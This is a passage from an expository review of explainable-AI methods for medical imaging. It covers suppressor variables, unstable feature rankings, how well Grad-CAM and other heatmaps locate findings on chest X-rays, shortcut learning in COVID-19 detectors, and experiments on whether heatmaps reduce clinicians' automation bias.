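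Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for how common methods treat a suppressor when the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all give it some importance. Showing only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor can have a larger weight than the feature with the signal. The best model's weight for x₂, divided by its weight for x₁, is −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its spreads in the two features. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the other feature's.

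Whether this is a fault depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the outcome the model predicts. The formula subtracts x₂, so an attribution that credits x₂ is faithful, but it would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ is related to the disease. The deletion tests described earlier can't detect this mistake, because removing x₂ makes the model worse.

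Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether the model "uses" x₂ in any ordinary sense. When the exposure changes in real images, x₁ and x₂ change together and the score stays the same. The score responds only when an explanation program changes x₂ alone, which creates images that never occur.

Haufe and colleagues think real data contain many suppressors. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model adjusts for age, and an attribution chart lists age as important. In photographs, lighting or an object that partly covers the target can play the same role. They also describe a radiologist who trusts a mammography model when its heatmap covers tissue that looks cancerous and rejects the model when the heatmap highlights something else. That radiologist would reject the model in the example above, even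 though it never makes a mistake.

### Correcting for noise and causes

Some methods do give x₂ a value of zero. One, called Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. In the example, the output equals the signal, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂. Wilming and colleagues observe that the methods that pass this test all use statistics of the training data, while those that use only the model fail. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models.

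Judging features one at a time can miss those that are informative only in combination, as Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley*. Suppose two test results are each positive or negative at random, and a disease is present exactly when they match. Neither result alone gives any information about the disease, so a method that looks at each feature separately would score both as unimportant, even though together they determine whether the disease is present.

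Looking at features together brings the suppressor back, though. Martin and Haufe use a blood test for diabetes taken after the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. We would expect a reading of 129 from a healthy person who ate 110 grams of carbohydrates or a diabetic who ate 10 grams. Given that reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it already explains the high value. Carbohydrates therefore count as evidence against diabetes in the Shapley values, and a reader of the chart might conclude that a sugary breakfast protects against the disease.

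The modified Shapley values treat the other features as if an experimenter had set them. If an experimenter fixes the glucose value, the size of the breakfast no longer gives any information about diabetes, so carbohydrates get a value of zero. This requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally cannot be recovered from the data alone. A doctor can draw that diagram for a blood test with three variables, but it is hard to see how anyone would draw one for the pixels of an X-ray.

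The same gap matters when people act on an explanation. In intensive care, a model that predicts deaths may respond strongly to a measurement that is only a symptom. Treating the symptom would then lower the predicted risk without changing the patient's chances of survival. Sarpong and Commey point out more generally that attributions describe causes only under certain assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

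Attributions may also respond to features simply because they stand out. *Feature salience* (2026) put watermarks on images and measured their share of the total importance. Haufe and colleagues report that heatmap methods highlight conspicuous features whether they help with the task, are a nuisance or were absent from the training images. A bright watermark on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a shortcut.

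### Which of two related features matters more

A lender might want to know whether income or the ratio of debt to income matters more for repayment. The two are usually strongly correlated, since the same debt is a smaller share of a larger income, so a model can rely on either and predict about equally well. The random numbers used in training may affect which one it relies on.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can then have three properties at once: matching each trained model, staying the same after retraining, and putting every pair of features in order. If one training run produces a model that relies more on income and another produces a model that relies more on the debt ratio, a fixed ranking of the two features must be wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the four-line proof with Lean, a program that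 verifies mathematical proofs. They misdescribe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that a method can't be both complete and linear, but their own proof doesn't depend on that theorem.

In a survey of 77 public data sets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% but leaves features with equal claims to importance tied. A tie is probably the accurate answer to the lender's general question. A rejected borrower's case is different because one particular model made the decision, and its attributions may describe that model correctly.

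Heatmaps have the same instability. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, trained classifiers for nine diagnoses on more than 870,000 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For each diagnosis, they trained ten versions on the same data with different random starting weights. All the classifiers performed well. Yet for most of the 12 explanation methods tested, different versions' maps of the same recording had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65. Each map could still be faithful to its own classifier, because networks can reach equally good predictions in different ways. But a cardiologist using a map to learn where a disease appears in the recording would get an answer that depends partly on the starting weights.

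### Where the model looked, and why

A heatmap over the lower left lung does not show which property of the lung affected the decision. The same area would be coloured whether the model used the cloudiness of the tissue, its texture, the size of the lung, or a difference from the other side. These properties have different medical meanings, and some of them may come from the scanner or the patient's position.

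Arends and colleagues give the example of the T wave, the bump that follows each heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. When a heatmap highlights the T wave, the relevant feature could be its height, its shape, or the time from the start of the beat to the end of the wave. Combinations of features are even harder to interpret. A raised segment in two of the chest recordings can be normal, but together with certain changes elsewhere it points to a lack of blood supply to the heart. A heatmap can mark all these places without showing that the model used them in combination.

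One proposed scale of explanation runs from 0, a bare score, to 5, an account like an expert's. Heatmaps reach level 1, which is location. At level 2, the user sees how a specific change affects the score, for example that shortening one interval in the recording makes the classifier more confident of a normal rhythm. The higher levels require medical names for the features and reasons they support the diagnosis.

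*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for photos of different bird species usually highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical. They do not show whether the colour, the texture or the shape of the beak determined the classification. The paper's method draws separate heatmaps for units inside the network and shows sample images that each unit responds to. This can narrow down the possibilities, but a person still has to work out what the samples have in common.

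### What a limited tool can still do

Defenders of post hoc explanations accept much of this. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, so any explanation people can understand must be partly false. Scientists tolerate similar inaccuracy in their own models, which omit or idealise a great deal but still teach them something. The essay adds that models built to be readable are also simplifications, at least of the world they describe.

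This defence depends on the essay's own condition that users know where the explanation departs from the truth. An engineer who ignores air resistance usually knows when that will cause trouble, but a radiologist looking at a heatmap seldom knows when it is misleading. The defence is much stronger for a developer who asks a narrow question and can check the answer.

The researchers who trained the classifier to tell doctors from nurses were in that position. Its heatmaps suggested gender bias, so they checked by counting the men and women in the training images. If the heatmaps had been highlighting a suppressor, the count would probably have come out even and the researchers would have dropped the suspicion.

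Arends and colleagues likewise recommend treating attribution maps as exploratory tools. If a heatmap makes a developer suspect that a classifier detects collapsed lungs by the chest drain, they can edit the drain out of a few hundred X-rays and compare the classifier's scores before and after, provided the edited images still look real. A safer check is to measure how often the classifier finds a collapsed lung in patients who have no drain.

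## Where heatmaps point in medical images

Radiologists can outline a tumour or a patch of pneumonia on an X-ray, so researchers can measure how often a heatmap marks the same place. The classifiers in these studies usually learn from labels for the whole image, such as "pneumonia", which don't include the location of the disease.

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the radiologist's outline. Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the area shared by the heatmap and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together. To calculate it, researchers must choose how bright a pixel has to be to count as highlighted. Suppose an outline covers 100 small squares, the highlighted area covers 300, and they have 80 in common. Together they cover 320 squares, so the overlap is 80/320 = 0.25. The same heatmap still counts as a hit if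 its brightest point is inside the outline.

### Heatmaps and radiologists on the same X-rays

In 2022, Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. According to Ridley's news report on the study, *Solving the 'black box'*, two experienced radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding (anything notable in an image). Three other radiologists marked the same images, which showed how closely experts agree.

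Grad-CAM located the findings best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the outlines was 24% lower than the three radiologists'. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) gives average hit rates of 59.9% for Grad-CAM and 80.1% for the radiologists on nine of the findings, leaving out tubes and other devices. Picking a square of the image at random would have been right 11.9% of the time.

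The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, the researchers suspected that the coarse grid was partly responsible, because the software stretched maps of 14 × 14 cells over images of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. If the image shows a chest 35 cm across, each cell is 2.5 cm wide. A round nodule 1 cm across fills about 13% of one cell, so a heatmap that highlights just the right cell has an overlap of at most 0.13. A collapsed lung often appears as a thin rim of air. If the rim is 1 cm wide and 10 cm long, a column of four cells that covers it has an overlap of 0.4. The grid can't be the whole explanation, though, because integrated gradients gives every pixel its own value and did worse than Grad-CAM.

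### Findings that are always in the same place

A heatmap can score highly even if it doesn't depend on the individual patient's image. Hearts are in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a fixed mark near the centre will usually hit an enlarged heart. When Gosai and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to point out enlarged hearts, it consistently chose central squares and was right 89.1% of the time.

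In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) measured how much of a heatmap's score comes from such regularities. He drew a box around the highlighted area, then moved it to the centre of the image, to a random position, or to a certain distance away. If the moved box does as well as the original, the heatmap's position has added nothing. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box succeeded every time. Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM beat the best moved box for only two to four of seven findings in ChestX-ray14, a large US collection, and for two of eight in the Stanford images. Three radiologists beat the best moved box for four to seven findings, so the test is difficult but possible to pass.

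The boxes were also too big, typically 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's box for CAM and 2.8 times for Grad-CAM. A box 5.9 times as large can't have an overlap above 1/5.9 = 0.17, even if it is perfectly centred.

### Four tests of eight methods

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested how well heatmaps locate abnormalities, along with three other properties. They used 10,675 chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and 14,863 for pneumonia. To test location, they compared each method with a single map, the same for every patient, that averaged all the radiologists' marks in the training and validation images. They also checked whether the heatmaps changed when random numbers replaced the network's weights, and whether they stayed similar when the researchers trained the same kind of network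 again (repeatability) or used a different kind (reproducibility).

In the table, the first answer is for collapsed lungs and the second for pneumonia.

| Method | Beats the average map | Responds to the weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| SmoothGrad | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Integrated gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
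| Smoothed integrated gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |

XRAI, which highlights whole regions according to their integrated gradients, was the only method that beat the average map. It scored 0.224 for collapsed lungs on a location measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.142 for the average map. But its heatmaps changed too little when the weights became random. Its good repeatability is less impressive as a result, because a method that depends little on the weights will draw similar heatmaps after retraining.

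Some of the other results depend on where the researchers set the pass mark. Guided backpropagation passed the weight test here, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps hardly changed. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps for the trained and random networks were less alike than its maps for two different patients. For the last two columns, they required a similarity of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concede that two networks need not have the same explanation.

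Arun and colleagues recommend training a network on the radiologists' outlines when the main goal is to locate the disease. Their network scored 0.404 for collapsed lungs, far above XRAI. However, such a network only predicts where the disease is, and doesn't explain how a separate classifier reached its diagnosis.

### Higher scores from newer methods

Newer methods have improved on Grad-CAM's location scores. *DD-CAM* (2026) looks for a minimal set of feature maps that preserves the network's decision, and draws the heatmap from those alone. On ChestX-ray14, its average overlap with radiologists' marks was 0.263, 4.4 times Grad-CAM's, but about 70% of the area it highlighted was still outside those marks. *CLARiTy* (2025) instead builds location into the network, a vision transformer that learns a mask for each disease during training. It scored 0.326 for masses, compared with 0.118 for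 an earlier method at the same image resolution.

A high figure may also reflect a lenient test. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of a chest X-ray system in Thailand, reports that the system's heatmaps located 77.9% of lesions with an overlap of at least 0.5. The rate was lowest for collapsed lungs, at 63.6%, and was 83.4% for nodules. An overlap of 0.5 requires at least half of the highlighted area to lie on the lesion. If 83.4% of nodules met that standard, the average share of highlighted area lying on the nodule would have to be above 0.4, but the study reports 0.13. Its criterion was probably looser than overlap as defined above, so the 77.9% can't be compared with figures from other studies.

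Heatmaps are harder to get right for three-dimensional scans because they also have to highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to its core.

Users can ask a multimodal language model where a finding is in an image. Gosai and colleagues laid a grid over each X-ray, named a finding that was present, and asked models for the square that showed it best. GPT-5, then newly released, was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and the medical model MedGemma 17.7%. Most of GPT-5's misses were close to the correct square or in a plausible part of the body, although it once pointed to a shoulder when asked about a collapsed lung. A model that names the correct square may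 still have relied on something else when it made its own diagnosis, so these answers are not heatmaps of that diagnosis.

### When a heatmap misses the lesion

When the brightest point falls outside the outline, the heatmap may be unfaithful, or it may be faithful to a classifier that uses a shortcut. Hit rate and overlap do not distinguish these cases, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. For example, much of a chest drain lies outside the area that the radiologists outlined, so a faithful heatmap of a classifier that relies on drains would score badly. Other cues are not confined to one place. An X-ray from a portable machine suggests that the patient is too ill to leave the ward, which makes pneumonia more likely, and signs of the machine may be spread over the whole image.

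Qiu's own method shows that a map can locate abnormalities better while being less faithful to the classifier. It multiplies the classifier's map by a second map from a separate network, which was trained without diagnoses and marks patches that look unusual compared with 1,000 other X-rays. In an exploratory comparison, the combined map overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes than Grad-CAM or CAM did. But the combined map was the least faithful of the three when Qiu tested which parts of the image affected the classifier's score. The second network added information about where abnormalities are, which the classifier may not have used.

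Sometimes other evidence suggests which explanation is right. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested Grad-CAM with a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the Stanford images. Across 520 findings, the hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network, 38.1% for the transformer and 88.8% for radiologists. In a larger set of 827 findings, the convolutional network's hit rate rose from 54.1% to 68.7% when they counted only the findings the network had detected. This makes sense, because a faithful heatmap is unlikely to highlight a lesion that the network overlooked. Some of the misses therefore came from the classifier and not from Grad-CAM. This also fits Saporta and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM located diseases better when the model was more confident.

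The transformer's hit rate fell instead, from 36.8% to 15.1%. Its Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP on how concentrated the evidence was on the chest, while LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other. The heatmap method seems more likely to be at fault here, although agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is faithful.

### The COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to find out what such networks learn. Like the earlier groups, they took their COVID-19 images from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific articles and websites. The images without COVID-19 came from ChestX-ray14, whose 112,120 X-rays all come from one US hospital.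 Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

The networks did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, and the results did not improve when the team counted only the Spanish patients whose X-rays showed a radiologist signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first collection, although all the Spanish images came from one region.

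Those tests showed that the networks relied on something specific to their training images, and the heatmaps suggested what it was. DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. In one COVID-19 case the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out.

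To test whether the letters affected the score, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the first image and rose about a million-fold for the second. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much in the first image, and only 4 raised them as much in the second. The heatmaps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the COVID-19 images. Moving the shoulders to the top of an image without COVID-19 raised the odds about 700-fold.

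DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to redraw X-rays of patients without COVID-19 to look like those of patients with it, and the reverse. The networks changed the letters and borders in the images, but they also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. The classifiers could therefore also have used real signs of disease, but the researchers concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from those signs.

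Testing at another hospital would not have revealed every shortcut. A network can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at a new hospital almost as well as at the old one. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and remain accurate. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want explanations to be a condition for clinical use. But a heatmap is much better at revealing that a detector relies on a letter in the corner than that it relies on a trait like sex, which has no single place in the image.

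Removing everything outside the lungs from an image is not enough to eliminate bias. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs before another made the diagnosis. The heatmaps then matched the areas radiologists consider important, but the experiments still showed bias from the image collections.

Searching for shortcuts this way also takes a lot of work. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to review large sets of heatmaps by hand, and proposes altering X-rays artificially to see how the score changes. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) objects that most such searches examine one image at a time and assume that a person can see the cue. It replaces them with an automated audit that combines many heatmaps to find suspicious regions.

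### Heatmaps as a warning at a new hospital

A hospital that buys a classifier needs to know which of the classifier's answers are wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could help. They took two networks trained on ChestX-ray14 and ran them on X-rays from the hospital that supplied that dataset, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms, so the test included many errors to detect.

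The researchers calculated how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings reported by the convolutional network were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest model scores, relative to each finding's cut-off, lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap raised the rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. A rule that combined both signals, tuned at the original hospital, was never meaningfully better than using model scores alone, and in Hanoi it was worse.

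Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a disease, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct answer. Their measure is crude because it scores a heatmap on the wrong lung the same as one on the lesion. A finer measure might do better, but a hospital can't compare a heatmap with the lesion's outline before somebody has found the lesion.

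Some of the convolutional network's errors at Stanford occurred because the score required to report a finding was too high for that hospital, which no heatmap could show. The network detected only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs there, down from 42.4% at the original hospital, although it still tended to give patients with the condition higher scores than those without it. Correcting the required score takes a sample of local X-rays with known diagnoses.

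## What heatmaps do to clinicians' decisions

The rule that Chapagai and colleagues tested at new hospitals reduced each heatmap to a single number. A clinician sees the whole heatmap, knows something about the patient, and could in principle notice when the heatmap makes no medical sense. This would make patients safer only if heatmaps helped clinicians reject the model's wrong advice without also making them reject its correct advice.

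Overall accuracy can improve even when heatmaps lead doctors to accept more of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right about 90 patients out of 100, and a doctor who sees its heatmaps accepts 5 more of the correct answers and 2 more of the wrong ones. The doctor gets 3 more patients right overall, but the model's mistakes have become more dangerous. The most useful experiments therefore include wrong advice on purpose and report those cases separately.

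### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and it can be strong even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. If the wrong suggestions were on more difficult mammograms, that would explain part of the least experienced readers' 60-point drop, but hardly all of it.

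Readers also seem to search less carefully when the AI finds nothing. *Automation bias in action* (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's breast screening service. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 test mammograms (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader found 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. A faithful heatmap could do little about this kind of error, because the model missed the cancer too.

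Other experiments have found much weaker effects. In *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave radiologists advice from a sham model that missed every aneurysm (a bulge in an artery of the brain) and raised a false alarm for 24% of the patients without one. Twenty-eight radiologists each read scans of 300 patients, 50 of whom had an aneurysm, which makes 1,400 readings of patients with the condition. On their own, the radiologists were right in 823 of these. After the sham advice, they gave up 44 of the 823 correct answers, or 5.3%, and corrected 7 of their 577 misses. The net loss was 37 correct readings, or 2.6% of the 1,400. The study's abstract mentions no heatmaps, so these figures probably show how far radiologists follow useless advice without a heatmap.

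In an online experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger. Experienced participants relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident during the assisted decisions relied on it more.

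The figures may be lower partly because of the kind of judgement involved. A radiologist who has found an aneurysm can still point to it if the model doesn't flag it. Rating a mammogram is a matter of degree, so a different rating from the AI can easily seem reasonable.

A model that is usually right can still help clinicians on average, even if it misleads them when it is wrong. In a randomised Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading work by 44%.

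### A randomised trial with a biased model

A randomised trial in 13 US states tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

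Each clinician judged two cases without a model and six with one. In three of the six, the advice came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model with a systematic bias. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's advice with image-based explanations and 231 to see the advice alone.

| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
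| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it. Clinicians who saw the biased advice did 2.3 points better with explanations than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a real benefit. Even with a 7.2-point gain, clinicians would have done about 4 points worse with the biased model than with no model.

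The trial used written cases, whereas a clinician at the bedside could have examined the patient again or ordered another test. Its main strength is that it randomly assigned who saw the explanations.

### Six radiologists and 200 mammograms

A smaller Italian study reached a much more favourable result. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, had six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI advice, and finally with the advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The advice resembled a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers secretly moved the advice up or down by one category, which can be the difference between a follow-up scan and a biopsy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead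 radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the details.

In each session with AI, six radiologists read 60 altered mammograms with wrong advice, for a total of 360 readings. In half of them, the radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, and in the other half they saw it afterwards and could revise their answer. The researchers called it automation bias when readers followed wrong advice they had seen first, and anchoring bias when wrong advice made them revise a correct answer.

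| | AI advice | AI advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first (automation bias) | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice second (anchoring bias) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps had a smaller effect on automation bias in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. The odds of following wrong advice with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them, which would lower the original 36.1% to about 24% instead of 17.8%.

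The two least experienced radiologists had the highest rate of automation bias and the largest drop, from 41.7% to 20.0%. With 30 readings each, that means 25 decisions fell to 12, which is weak evidence about junior radiologists in general. AuntMinnieEurope adds that half of the mammograms showed cancer and that the AI's error rate was far higher than in a commercial product. The percentages therefore don't show how often such errors would happen in a screening programme, where most women are healthy.

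### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is in the readers. A breast radiologist can judge whether a highlighted spot is a lesion, but many hospital clinicians would find it harder to make that kind of judgment on a chest X-ray. Knowing the location is also more useful for assessing a small breast mass than for assessing heart failure, whose signs can be spread across both lungs.

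But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no such benefit in another mammography experiment, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numerical information reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues. Rezazade Mehrizi's team designed those explanations by hand instead of computing them from a model, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, the finding makes it doubtful that the readers' skill and the type of image alone explain the Italian result.

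The order of the sessions may explain part of it. Every radiologist saw the heatmaps last, after reading each mammogram twice and completing a full session with an AI that was wrong about 60 of the 200 cases. A month is long enough to forget most images, but a radiologist who has learned to doubt the advice may well remain sceptical. If half the radiologists had seen the heatmaps in the second session and half in the third, the researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from that of experience with the AI. The US trial and the experiment with 92 radiologists avoided this problem by comparing different groups, and neither found a clear protective effect.

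The heatmaps may also have contained the right answer. AuntMinnieEurope describes a change to the recommendation but doesn't mention one to the heatmap. If the researchers altered only the recommendation, the heatmap still came from the model's original calculation. Suppose the model correctly rated a mass as suspicious and the researchers lowered the rating by one category. The radiologist would then see a reassuring category next to a heatmap that highlighted the mass, and the contradiction would be a good reason to look again.

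When a model makes a real mistake, its heatmap does not contradict its advice in this way, because the same faulty calculation produces both. If a model mistakes normal dense tissue for a tumour, the heatmap will probably highlight that tissue and seem to support the advice. The Italian study may therefore have measured how well radiologists use a second, more accurate source of information, rather than whether a heatmap exposes the errors of the model that produced it. An experiment with the model's own natural errors would show whether it does.

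In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a saliency map can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

### Good ratings and few safety tests

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Most of the studies tested heatmaps or other feature attributions. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

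| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for a method | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The encouraging results in the first rows rest largely on what clinicians said about the explanations, and more trust is good only if the model is reliable. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought.

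Some of the 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions combine the benefit of the AI with the benefit of the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues include an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction. The further gain with the heatmap was one more correct answer for every five surgeons, which was not statistically significant.

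The heatmaps led surgeons to change some of their answers, but 31% of those changes were wrong. If every change either corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong, a net gain of 0.8 points means that the heatmaps changed only about 2% of the surgeons' answers.

The studies are also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. Those eight include the neurosurgeon experiment and one by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, who investigated different levels of explanation in breast cancer care in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). In their experiment, 28 clinicians received progressively more detail, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The added detail didn't affect their trust, but they found the more detailed versions of the AI harder to understand and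 made less accurate diagnoses with them than with the simplest version.

The other five safety tests offer little support for heatmaps either. Color-coded heatmaps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. Explanations based on attributes and typical examples raised six clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. Another ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, whichever explanation they saw, and the review reports that they did so even in cases the researchers had deliberately misclassified. The two positive results came from Cabitza and colleagues, whose explanations showed doctors similar cases, or arguments for and against a diagnosis, to make them stop and compare. No safety test in the review shows that an ordinary heatmap protects clinicians from a model's errors.

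The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers studies up to November 2025, so it doesn't include the Italian study, which came later. It also excludes explanations for health records and other non-image data.

### In an emergency department

Only four of the 51 studies took place during real patient care. In one, Carlile and colleagues put a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps into routine use in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues report that the model was accurate but that the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

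Emergency physicians can ask about symptoms, check blood oxygen and order further tests, so a heatmap on one X-ray influences them less than it does in an experiment where they have little besides the image. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate both the benefit and the harm of heatmaps. Another of the four studies reported significantly better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres, so the result from one emergency department doesn't apply everywhere.

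### Seeing the heatmap before the diagnosis

In most of these experiments, clinicians saw the heatmap with the model's answer or after it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) presented the heatmap before the answer, which shows what a heatmap contributes by itself. Their 94 participants were radiographers, who take X-rays, and radiography students. Each looked at up to three X-ray examinations of arms or hands and decided whether anything was wrong, first without AI help, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence.

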